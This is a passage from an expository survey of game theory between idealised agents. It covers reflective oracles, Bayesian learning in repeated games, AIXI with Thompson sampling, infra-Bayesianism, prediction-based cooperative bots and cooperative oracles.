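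Fallenstein and colleagues compare their oracle to a test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in connection with causal decision theory. An action passes if it still looks best to an agent who knows she is going to take it. If Bob predicts Ann accurately, choosing heads or tails fails the test, but tossing a coin passes because she has nothing to gain by changing her mind.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with an oracle

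Adding 1 to each Prisoner's Dilemma payoff and dividing by 4 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation is then worth 0.75 to each player, and mutual defection is worth 0.25. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be cooperation, and let q be the probability that Bob cooperates.

- Cooperating is worth 0.75q to Ann.
- Defecting is worth q + 0.25(1 − q), or 0.25 + 0.75q.
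- The difference is −0.25 whatever q is, so Ann's comparison machine returns 1 with probability (−0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.375.

Since 0.375 is below ½, every reflective oracle returns 0 to Ann's query, and she defects. Bob's comparison machine gives the same number, so he defects too. Neither answer is random, because neither query falls on the threshold.

Like other causal agents, they defect even against exact copies of themselves, because W(1) replaces Ann's move but doesn't change Bob's query to the oracle. When a reader of Fallenstein's post asked whether the agents would defect, Fallenstein said yes and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature."

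The oracle doesn't require causal decision theory, and Taylor tried to use the oracle to build an updateless agent. This agent considers what would happen if the oracle gave a certain answer every time anyone in the world made the agent's query. An exact copy makes the same query, so the two cooperate. But Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, called the attempt unsatisfactory because the agent acts as if its decision determines only what exact copies of it do. A logically equivalent program that is written differently makes a different query, so the agent defects against it, just as CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with an extra space.

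### Opponents as an ordinary part of the world

Agents with a reflective oracle don't need a list of players, which classical game theory starts from. Ann's program W might describe a room with a table, a clock and a machine that happens to be Bob, and her agent treats all three the same way. If Bob is an agent of the same kind, the two play an equilibrium without either needing to know they are in a game.

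Reflective oracles do not explain how agents arrive at consistent beliefs. Classical game theory assumes such beliefs, and here the oracle supplies them. Its existence rests on the same kind of theorem as the existence of Nash equilibrium. Still, the oracle does more than an equilibrium of a single game, because one table covers every program that can query it, including worlds that nobody has described as games, and each agent uses it to make its own decision.

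The construction also removes the hierarchy in which each type of machine could answer questions only about the types below it. A version of this hierarchy appears in Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No ordinary program can carry it out. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a deterministic oracle doesn't remove the hierarchy, because the best predictor of programs that use one such oracle always needs a stronger one. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is itself one of the programs it considers, so it can predict a world that it is part of.

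### Several consistent answers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every reflective oracle leads the agents to the same result, but many games have several equilibria. By the converse theorem, some reflective oracles lead the agents to each equilibrium, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one they reach. When a reader asked whether this left bargaining problems to the oracle, Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle".

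The same happens with programs that don't maximise anything. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program that queries the oracle about whether the other's program cooperates with probability above ½, and cooperates if the answer is 1. This is perhaps the closest an oracle machine can come to FairBot. If Bob's program is certain to cooperate, Ann's must cooperate too, and vice versa, so mutual cooperation is consistent. Mutual defection is also consistent, as is each program tossing a fair coin. Two FairBots have only one possible outcome because of Löb's theorem, but here the outcome depends on which oracle the programs use. Someone who picked the oracle to make the programs cooperate would be imposing cooperation by fiat, and later work looked for a better way to choose the oracle.

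### Why no program can replace the oracle

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show this with what is essentially the liar paradox. Suppose a program could estimate, with an error of at most ⅓, the probability that O returns 1 to any given query. One could then write a program T that estimates this probability for the query (T, ½) and returns 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise.

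T tosses no coins and never calls O, so it always returns the same number. O must therefore answer the query about T with certainty. An error of ⅓ is too small to confuse a probability of 0 with a probability of 1, so T correctly computes O's answer and returns the opposite. O is then wrong about T, so it isn't reflective. The liar caused no contradiction when it could only draw a random answer from the oracle, but it would if it could calculate the probability of that answer.

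Leike and colleagues also proved that a program can approach some reflective oracle in the limit, though it can't determine how close it is at any point. *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about machines that finish within a time limit. The guarantee of equilibrium also requires all the agents to use the same oracle. If Ann's and Bob's FairBot-like programs used different oracles, Ann's oracle might answer as though both programs cooperate and Bob's as though both defect. Ann's program would then cooperate while Bob's defected.

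## Learning to predict opponents in repeated games, 1993 to 2025

A reflective oracle gives two strangers consistent predictions of each other before either has moved. Players who meet repeatedly can instead learn to predict each other from past moves. Economists were studying this kind of learning before MIRI existed, and they faced a version of the same circular problem. What Ann should learn to expect from Bob depends on how he plays, which depends on what he is learning to expect from her.

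The usual model of a learner is Bayesian. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history of play. Ann starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy Bob might be using. After each round, she multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance it gave to Bob's actual move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. She plays a best reply to these beliefs, meaning a strategy that maximises her expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

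### What a grain of truth achieves

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and best-respond to them come to predict each other accurately, provided those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, which means it gives non-zero probability to the strategies the opponents really use. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Players must know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves, but they don't need to know anyone else's payoffs.

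The grain can be tiny. Suppose Ann gives Bob's true strategy a prior probability of 1/1000. Her probability for any sequence of his moves is a weighted average over all the strategies she considers, so it is at least 1/1000 of the true probability. Each bad forecast tends to shrink the ratio of her probability to the true one. Since that ratio can't fall below 1/1000, she can't go on making bad forecasts forever. Her total expected error over the infinite game is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

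Ann learns the probabilities of Bob's moves, so if he chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin, she learns that each is equally likely but still can't predict which he will make. She also learns only how he responds to what she actually does, so she may remain quite wrong about how he would have responded to something she never tried.

### Lists that contain their own best replies

The theorem requires Ann's prior to include Bob's strategy and Bob's prior to include Ann's. Each player's strategy is a best reply to their own prior, so the two requirements depend on each other. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that players whose priors include the whole class have best replies within it.

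A Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially if each player is certain of the other's strategy from the start, but then neither has anything to learn. Kalai and Lehrer gave a slightly richer example, using a list of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The list also includes the strategy that never defects first.

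Suppose Ann is sure that Bob never defects first, and that she values each round's payoff at d times the previous round's. Cooperating forever is worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, or 2/(1 − d). Defecting gives her 3 once and then 0, so she prefers to cooperate if d is above ⅓. If she thinks Bob will probably defect soon, she may want to defect just before he does. In both cases her best reply is on the list. Leike and colleagues note that two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

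This no longer holds once a familiar strategy, Tit for Tat, is added to the list. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. If Ann thinks that Bob may be playing it, she may want to defect at some point and then return to cooperation. The original strategies never return to cooperation after a defection, and Tit for Tat never defects first, so Ann's best reply may no longer be on the list. One can add the missing strategy, but the best reply to the longer list is then usually another strategy that isn't on it, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre at Oxford, explained.

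A player who is uncertain which of many strategies she faces has to be ready for all of them, which tends to make her own strategy more complicated than any of them. She also cannot consider every possible strategy, because for any method of forecasting her opponent's next move, some strategy plays left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most ½, and right otherwise. Against that strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least ½ in every round.

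### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

The economist John Nachbar showed that choosing a better list does not remove this difficulty. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) gives a small example with repeated Matching Pennies, where Ann is again the player who wants the coins to match. Each player thinks the other either tosses a fair coin every round, always plays heads, or always plays tails, and gives each possibility a prior probability of ⅓.

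If Bob plays heads in the first round, Ann can rule out "always tails". "Always heads" is now twice as likely as the fair coin, so she expects heads again with probability ⅔ + ½ · ⅓ = ⅚. Her best reply is to play either heads or tails in the first round and then match whatever Bob did. No strategy on the list does this. By the same reasoning, Bob's best reply is to play the opposite of what Ann did.

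Now suppose both happen to open with heads.

1. In the second round Ann plays heads, expecting heads, and Bob plays tails, also expecting heads. Bob wins.
2. Ann has now seen one head and one tail, so she concludes that Bob is tossing a fair coin. Nothing she does can improve her chances against a fair coin, so she may as well go on playing heads.
3. Bob sees heads every time and goes on playing tails.

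Ann loses every round from the second onwards, and her beliefs give her no reason to change. Her prior does not include Bob's actual strategy, which is to open with heads and then play the opposite of her first move. The players could toss fair coins, as they would in equilibrium, but this is a best reply only for someone who has already ruled out the other two strategies.

The general theorem concerns three properties of a class of strategies. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives the clearest version.

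- The class is learnable if each player comes to forecast the other accurately whenever both use strategies from it.
- It is varied if it contains simple variants of its own members, such as a strategy with heads and tails swapped, treats the two players alike, and contains a deterministic relative of every strategy that randomises.
- It is consistent if each player has a best reply inside it, at least to any desired degree of approximation.

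In a large family of games, no class has all three. The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In Matching Pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy for Ann is the strategy for Bob that always plays the opposite side. This is Ann's strategy with heads and tails swapped, so a varied class contains it. If the class is also learnable, Ann would come to predict that she was about to lose every round. She would then do better to change her strategy, so her original strategy was not a best reply.

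Randomising doesn't help her, because if a randomising strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy it might imitate, and the class contains one of these. Nachbar's later paper shows that the conclusion holds even if players randomise and only nearly maximise their payoffs. The abstract of the published first paper, Nachbar (1997), states the odd consequence that each player chooses a strategy "that his opponent was certain would not be played".

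This argument does not apply to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the players care little about the future, because defecting in every round is then a best reply to anything. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) found a wider set of exceptions. Nachbar requires players to be able to learn any strategy in the class, but two players who both choose best replies only need to learn the play that best replies produce. In a game where both players get nothing by choosing the same side, Bob would have to lower his own payoff to be Ann's evil twin, so Ann can reasonably ignore the possibility. Norman shows that Bayesian learning can succeed in many such coordination games. It still fails in Matching Pennies, where Bob gains from being the twin.

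### AIXI and the reflective oracle

The problem took a more extreme form in artificial intelligence research with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI treats everything outside itself as an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Its prior covers every environment an ordinary program can compute and gives each a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for that environment. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

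AIXI considers only environments that an ordinary program can generate, and no ordinary program can compute what AIXI does. It therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI, so two AIXIs that meet have no grain of truth about each other. Limiting the size of the programs doesn't solve this, because an agent that considers all programs of a given size generally needs more computing power than any one of them.

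Leike and colleagues solved the problem by letting every program, including the agents, consult the same reflective oracle. The construction goes as follows:

1. List all probabilistic programs that can query the oracle O. Each defines an environment, which takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Where a program might run forever, O fills in the missing probability. Call the resulting class M.
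2. Choose a prior that gives every environment in M some weight, as AIXI does with ordinary programs. The agent's forecast is the average of all their forecasts, weighted by how well each has done so far.
3. A program with access to O can compute this average. The average is therefore itself an environment in M.
4. For any environment in M, a program with access to O can also choose a best action, by asking O to compare the actions as the agents of the previous section did.
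5. A Bayesian agent with a prior over M is thus a program that uses O. A world made up of a computable game and several such agents is in M too.

If Ann and Bob are both agents of this kind, each considers a class of environments, M, that includes the one with the other agent in it. Neither has to be more powerful than the other. M also contains every environment that an ordinary program can compute, whichever reflective oracle the agents share.

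Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class lacks deterministic versions of some of its strategies. One such strategy queries the oracle in round t for the action the t-th program on the list would take, then takes the other action. If the t-th program is deterministic, the strategy always differs from it in round t, so no deterministic program in the class can match the strategy in every round. The class does contain best replies, but when two actions are equally good, the oracle may have to choose between them at random.

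The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued differently, starting from the fact that a rational player randomises between two actions only if they are exactly equally good. If one shifts the payoffs of Matching Pennies by small random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomising and cannot all predict one another. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) reply in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that their class is countable and so excludes shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also fill in the forecasts of programs that never finish in a way that makes two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection within the theory, but it requires the oracle to adjust the players' beliefs very precisely.

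With this class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to players who know the game they are repeating. For every ε > 0, Bayesian players with suitable priors over the class eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Leike and colleagues treated this result as immediate. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper neither stated nor proved it quite correctly, and they supply the proof. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing almost as if they were tossing fair coins, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

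### Bayesian players who never find out

Things are different if the players have to learn the game as well. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann and Bob play Matching Pennies forever without knowing which game they are playing, or even that there is another player. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0.

Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always plays heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by switching to always heads, or Bob could by switching to tails, tails, heads.

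They don't change because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior. Each is nearly certain that departing from the routine would bring a reward of 0 forever after, which is worse than even Bob's ⅓. Since neither departs, neither sees evidence against this belief. Both give some weight to the true environment and come to predict their own rewards accurately, yet they never reach an equilibrium.

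A grain of truth therefore makes Ann's forecasts accurate only for the actions she takes. This limitation matters less in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, because players there know their own payoffs and so can't believe that a penny showing tails will ruin them.

### Thompson sampling

The remedy is for agents to experiment more than a Bayesian would. Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, does this in a simple way:

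1. Draw one environment at random, giving each the probability that the agent currently assigns to it.
2. Act as if this environment were certainly the true one, and keep to the best policy for it until the rewards still to come after that point make up only a small fraction of the total remaining.
3. Update the probabilities on what happened, and draw again. The small fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the trials grow longer.

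Bob's routine gives him no evidence about whether departing from it is safe, so he still assigns some probability to environments in which it is. Eventually he samples one of these environments, plays tails for a while, and finds that nothing terrible happens.

The main theorem of Leike and colleagues is that this is enough:

**If every agent uses Thompson sampling over M, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 as time passes.**

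The proof treats the game and all the other agents as Ann's environment. Thompson samplers are programs that can run with the oracle, so this environment is in M. Earlier work on single agents had shown that a Thompson sampler's expected reward approaches the best possible in any environment of such a class. Applying this result to every agent gives the theorem.

Its guarantee covers only the situations that the agents reach, so Ann may still have a poor plan for responding to an action that Bob never takes. The guarantee also measures each agent against the best it can do from its current position. If Bob's experiment really had led to a reward of 0 forever, every action afterwards would be equally good, and he would count as playing a best reply. A Bayesian agent's caution can be foolish, as in the example, but in a world with real traps it may keep the agent out of them.

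The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents approach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating for as long as the other player does, provided both players are patient enough. The agents may end up in either equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues made these results more rigorous and more general. Each player can have a different set of actions, as long as it is finite. The game can be any computable extensive-form game, meaning one that unfolds over time and in which players may see different things. It can be a single infinite game instead of a small one repeated, and the players need not know at the start that they have opponents. For Thompson sampling, the prior's weights must add up to exactly 1, which AIXI's usual weights do not, because otherwise the agent might try to draw an environment and never finish.

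### Computable in the limit

Both papers show that the strategies in these theorems can be computable in the limit, which is a weaker property than being computable. A quantity is computable in the limit if some ordinary program produces an endless series of guesses that converges to it.

To guess whether a program ever stops, one can run it and keep guessing "no", switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, so it is eventually right for every program. But after a billion rounds of "no", one still can't tell whether the guess is final. Whether a program stops is therefore computable in the limit, even though no single program can answer the question for all programs.

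Leike and colleagues find a reflective oracle in a similar way. Their search works through a list of all possible queries. At stage k, it tries a table of answers to the first k queries, with each answer rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It runs the machines in those queries for k steps each and checks that nothing they have done so far contradicts the table. If the table passes, the search extends it to stage k + 1. If no extension passes, the search backs up and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so each part of the answer changes only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

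Leike and colleagues compare the result to an anytime algorithm, which gives its best answer so far whenever it is interrupted. The comparison is fair, except that a useful anytime algorithm normally also gives some indication of how good its answer is. No program could do that here, because a program that could detect when its error had become small could compute the oracle, which is impossible. Ann has to choose her first move using an answer that the search may later change. If she interrupts her search after a thousand steps and Bob interrupts his after two thousand, their tables may also disagree.

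### The shared oracle

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that these agents converge to equilibrium "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". This is true of the learning, since nobody tells Ann what Bob's strategy is, but every theorem assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued soon after the 2016 paper that this assumption is too strong.

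There are many reflective oracles, and Kosoy saw every reason to think that realistic substitutes for them would also come in many versions. If different people build Ann and Bob, nothing guarantees that the two agents will use the same oracle. If they don't, Bob's strategy may be outside Ann's class, and she again has no grain of truth. Kosoy connected this problem with the oracle's role in determining which equilibrium the agents play, which real agents would presumably have to negotiate. The objection would be much weaker if there were a natural family of oracles such that an agent with one could work out what an agent with another would do, but nobody had found such a family.

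Kosoy also doubted that reflective oracles were the right kind of ability to study. Other agents are only one kind of thing too complex for an agent to simulate, and one would expect an intelligent agent to handle them with the same general skills it uses for the rest. But reflective oracles don't seem to help predict anything except other agents. Kosoy was less concerned that no program can compute a reflective oracle, since limited versions seemed feasible.

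Wyeth and colleagues largely concede the main point, calling the shared oracle a critical assumption and finding it hard to see how anyone could justify it. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent can safely use its own oracle to learn about ordinary computable environments, since the class includes these whichever oracle the agent has. But the theory was meant for two equally powerful agents that arrive separately, and that case remains unexplained.

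### Incomplete models

Kosoy's alternative was to let Ann use an incomplete model of Bob, which predicts some features of what will happen and leaves the rest open. For example, Ann may have noticed that Bob's second move in each pair is always the opposite of his first, but have no idea what the first will be. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign a probability to the first move. Ann's incomplete model instead consists of all the probability distributions that fit this pattern. She can hold such a model without simulating Bob, and it can be correct even if he is more complex than she is.

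She then needs a way to act without definite probabilities. Kosoy first proposed that she minimise her greatest possible regret, the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got had she known the true distribution. Suppose Ann knows nothing about Bob in Matching Pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and she plays heads with probability x. If Bob plays heads, her regret is 1 − x. If he plays tails, it is x. The larger of the two is smallest when x is ½. So she tosses a fair coin, as in equilibrium, without predicting anything or consulting an oracle.

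From 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the idea under the name infra-Bayesianism, with a different rule: the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case its model allows. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that knows nothing about its opponent defects, because defecting guarantees at least 0 and cooperating risks −1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partial regularity in the opponent's behaviour may be enough for the agent to cooperate. If Ann expects Bob to cooperate in at least nine rounds out of ten as long as she always cooperates, then under her model always cooperating guarantees her an average of at least 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 1 = 1.7 per round, whichever rounds he defects in.

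Such an example assumes that Ann has already found a suitable regularity and that Bob behaves accordingly. In 2016, Kosoy listed convergence to equilibrium as still unproven, and probably requiring extra assumptions about the game. The later results are strongest for a single learner facing an adversary, in effect a game of pure conflict. They limit how far the learner falls short of the payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known the adversary's constraints from the start. For games in which both sides can gain, a 2024 proposal called infra-Bayesian haggling has agents start with optimistic models of what they can get and abandon those that the other's play refutes. Its proponents argued that such agents would settle on outcomes where no alternative is better for everyone, but they presented this as a research direction and gave no general proof.

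## Choosing among consistent predictions, 2016 to 2018

Two players who share a reflective oracle can predict each other's probabilities exactly, but this often doesn't determine what they will do. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program that cooperates with the same probability that it predicts for the other. Such a program can pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, ask the oracle whether the other's probability of cooperating is above that threshold, and cooperate if the oracle returns 1. If Ann cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q, consistency requires only that p equals q, so each player may get anything from 0 to 2.

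Löb's theorem settles the outcome between two FairBots but not in this case, so MIRI's researchers looked for a replacement, first in the players' programs and then in the oracle.

### NicerBot

NicerBot predicts how likely its opponent is to cooperate, then cooperates with a probability higher by a small ε, up to a maximum of 1. Two NicerBots can't both stay below 1, because each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. If one reaches 1, so does the other. Full cooperation is therefore the only consistent outcome, whichever reflective oracle they share.

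Against DefectBot, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, so it gets −ε and DefectBot gets 3ε. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out a less obvious fault, that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. Suppose Ann submits NicerBot and Bob submits a program that cooperates with probability 1 − ε. Ann's program still cooperates with certainty, so Bob gets 3 − (1 − ε) = 2 + ε, whereas he would have got 2 by submitting NicerBot. Two NicerBots are therefore not a program equilibrium. Bob gains only ε, but if Ann also switches to a program that cooperates with probability 1 − ε, each of them gets 2 − 2ε.

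This fault depends on the program's exact form. A variant could cooperate with probability ε and otherwise copy the predicted probability, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q overall. Bob's payoff against it is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, which is highest at q = 1 as long as ε is below ⅔. He no longer gains by cooperating less, so two copies of the variant are in equilibrium. DefectBot can still exploit the variant, though.

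According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, Garrabrant and his collaborators wanted either an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, even by ε, or a proof that no such agent exists. An agent that looks only at its opponent's probability of cooperating cannot meet these conditions. It has to defect when that probability is 0 to avoid exploitation, so mutual defection between two copies is consistent, with each correctly predicting that the other will defect. To rule out this outcome, either the players have to predict more than a single probability or the choice of oracle has to be restricted.

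### Predictions of predictions

Garrabrant tried giving the players more to predict. In his framework, a player receives a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter is a sample of what the opponent will do, the second is what the opponent predicts the player will do, the third is what the opponent predicts that the player predicts, and so on. If Ann's string begins CD, Bob will cooperate even though he predicts she will defect. A string can also be empty, which means the player has no prediction. A program must specify a move for this case, although it occurs with probability zero in the real game.

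The strings have to be accurate, and an imaginary sequence of moves makes them so:

1. Choose at random which player goes first. That player gets an empty string and makes a move.
2. The other player gets a string consisting of that move, and replies.
3. The players go on taking turns forever. Each one's string lists all the moves so far, with the latest first.
4. A player's probability of cooperating in the real game is the share of Cs among that player's moves in the long run, averaged over everything that was random.

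Programs can look at only a limited number of letters. Garrabrant expected a standard result about random processes to show that the long-run shares converge, but did not write out a proof.

ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if its string is empty and otherwise plays the first letter, which amounts to playing Tit for Tat in an imagined game. Two copies produce the sequence C, C, C, ..., so they cooperate with certainty. If ProbabilisticFairBot goes first against DefectBot, the sequence is C, D, D, D, ..., and the single C makes no difference in the long run. Because ProbabilisticFairBot ends up cooperating exactly as often as its opponent, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 3q − q = 2q. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating with certainty, so two ProbabilisticFairBots are in equilibrium, unlike two NicerBots.

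ProbabilisticPrudentBot takes more rules, and Garrabrant thought that a simpler version probably existed. It uses the first of these that applies:

1. If the string has at most one letter, defect.
2. If it has two or three letters, cooperate.
3. If it begins CDC, defect.
4. If it is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, defect.
5. Otherwise, play the first letter.

| Opponent | First to move | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
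| **Itself** | either | D D C C C C C C … |
| **ProbabilisticFairBot** | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | D D C C C C C C … |
| **ProbabilisticFairBot** | ProbabilisticFairBot | C D D C C C C C … |
| **CooperateBot** | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | D C C C D C D C … |
| **CooperateBot** | CooperateBot | C D C C C D C D … |

In the fourth row, Ann's ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Ann's program defects on the empty string. On its second turn the string is CD, so it cooperates by rule 2. On its third turn the string is CCCD, so it defects by rule 4. On every later turn the string begins CDC, so it keeps defecting by rule 3, and Ann gets 3 in the real game. Like the original PrudentBot, the program cooperates with itself and with the fair program, exploits CooperateBot, and is unexploitable.

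The original PrudentBot checks only how its opponent treats DefectBot. This version checks how the opponent would treat the player itself if the player defected, because a string that begins CDC means the opponent cooperates with the player while predicting the player will defect.

The move a program makes when it has no prediction can decide the whole match. Suppose Bob submits a copy of ProbabilisticFairBot changed only to defect on an empty string. If Ann's ordinary ProbabilisticFairBot goes first, every move in the sequence is C, and if Bob's program goes first, every move is D. Each program therefore cooperates with probability ½, and each player gets 3 · ½ − ½ = 1. If both programs defect on an empty string, both players get 0. A programmer still has to choose cooperation as the starting point, just as FairBot's programmer chose to make cooperation the action that needs a proof. But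 the choice is at least in the player's own code, and Bob's choice to defect lowers his own payoff.

### Who makes the predictions

A commenter on *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* noted that no single method can determine the outcome of every match. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when a certain calculation would finish in fewer steps than its string has letters. The program cooperates in the long run if the calculation finishes and always defects if it doesn't, so a method that could always determine which happens would solve the halting problem. The commenter was fairly sure that this difficulty disappears if every program comes with a provable limit on how many letters it reads.

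The same commenter had a more serious objection. Real agents presumably have no oracle to supply prediction strings, so they would have to generate the predictions themselves and compute the long-run behaviour of both players. Bob could also cheat with a program that acts like ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string and defects when the string is infinite. To guard against such cheating, Ann and Bob would each have to look for a proof that the other's program follows the framework's rules and reads only a limited number of letters. Each would then adopt the framework on finding a proof that the other does, which is how two FairBots cooperate. If Ann and Bob can do that, they may as well use their proofs to cooperate directly.

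Garrabrant called the post "very hand-waivey" and listed many open problems. One was to connect the strings with logical induction, so that players who learn to predict each other would cooperate without anyone supplying the predictions. It was also unclear whether equilibria exist in other games, because a small change in a program can cause a large change in the outcome.

### A probabilistic version of Payor's lemma

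Payor's lemma, which Critch applied to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, later offered another way to get from uncertain beliefs to cooperation. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) replaces proof with confidence. Fix a threshold c between 0 and 1, and let B(x) mean that x has a probability above c. The lemma is then:

**If ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then ⊢ x.**

The proof has the same six lines as the original. It works because it requires less of B than Löb's theorem does. Löb's theorem needs a rule by which confidence in "if a then b" and confidence in a together give confidence in b. Probabilities don't obey this rule. If c is 0.9, each of the two statements may have a probability of just under 0.1 of being false, so the probability of b may be barely above 0.8. In general, the probability of b is only guaranteed to exceed 2c − 1, and more steps of this kind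 weaken the guarantee further. Payor's proof needs only that when "if a then b" is provable, b is at least as probable as a.

To apply this to a game, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose that each member cooperates when confident of "if we are confident of x, then x is true". Then universal defection can't be a consistent prediction. If the members expected it, they would not be confident of x, so the conditional would be true because its first half is false. Knowing this, they would be confident of the conditional and cooperate. If they are instead confident of x, they must be at least as confident of the conditional, so they also cooperate. A reader of *Comparing Payor & Löb* likened the arrangement to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project on condition that enough others promise too.

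Demski was not sure that the lemma's assumptions about probability were good ones. They are consistent, but only because they allow every statement to have probability 1. One would want to add that refutable statements have probability 0 and that probabilities add up in the usual way. Demski did not know whether the enlarged set would be consistent, because it lets the agent reason about its own probabilities and hence about sentences like "this sentence has a probability below ½". Later that year, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar 2023) placed the lemma in a fuller logic of this kind. In Kumar's version, a group cooperates once the evidence that it will cooperate exceeds each member's threshold, though no program can compute the probabilities involved.

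The rule about refuted statements would also make the simplest player of this kind exploitable. Suppose Ann's program cooperates when it assigns the conditional a high probability, and Bob submits DefectBot. Then x is "Ann and Bob both cooperate", which Ann can refute, so its probability is 0. The conditional is again trivially true, so Ann's program assigns it probability 1, cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1. In the original version with proofs, her program would have to prove that x has no proof. Peano Arithmetic can't do this without proving its own consistency, so the program defects. With probabilities, the reasoning that rules out mutual defection also makes Ann cooperate with an opponent who is certain to defect, much as NicerBot does, but without the small ε that limits NicerBot's losses.

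### Cooperative oracles

The other approach keeps the programs unchanged and restricts the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues had proved that reflective oracles exist, but there are many. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) introduced joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon on how to choose a good one. Each program comes with a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. When several sets of predictions are consistent, a cooperative oracle uses one that is, roughly, Pareto optimal for the programs involved. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.

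The method finds all the consistent outcomes before comparing them. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Ann's fair set might contain the outcomes with p ≤ q, where she cooperates no more than Bob does, and Bob's might contain those with q ≤ p. The outcomes in both sets have p = q and give each player 2p, so the only Pareto optimum among them is p = q = 1, where both cooperate.

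A fair set must give the player an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and the acceptable responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is in everyone's fair set. To show that one of these outcomes is Pareto optimal, we can keep only those that are best for the first player, then the best of those for the second, and so on. None of the remaining outcomes can be improved for one player without hurting another.

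Requiring Pareto optimality does not rule out mutual defection if an observer's preferences are opposed to the players'. Suppose a jailer wants Ann and Bob to spend as long in prison as possible but cannot influence what they do. Any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. An oracle that has to serve all programs cannot avoid this problem, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

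The remedy in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* is to ignore onlookers. Say that one player depends on another if the first player's program or utility function refers to the second, either directly or through a chain of others. A change is then a stratified Pareto improvement for Ann if:

- it makes Ann better off,
- it makes nobody she depends on worse off, and
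- it leaves alone everyone who doesn't depend on her.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation meets all three conditions. The jailer depends on Ann and Bob, but they don't depend on him, so his loss doesn't count. The third condition is needed because one oracle serves every game at once. Without it, an oracle might help the players of one game while harming players in an unrelated game.

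With finitely many players, there is always an outcome that nobody can improve in this sense. One can find it by starting with a group whose members depend only on each other, picking a Pareto optimal outcome for them, and fixing their actions. One then does the same for players who depend on that group, and continues until nobody is left.

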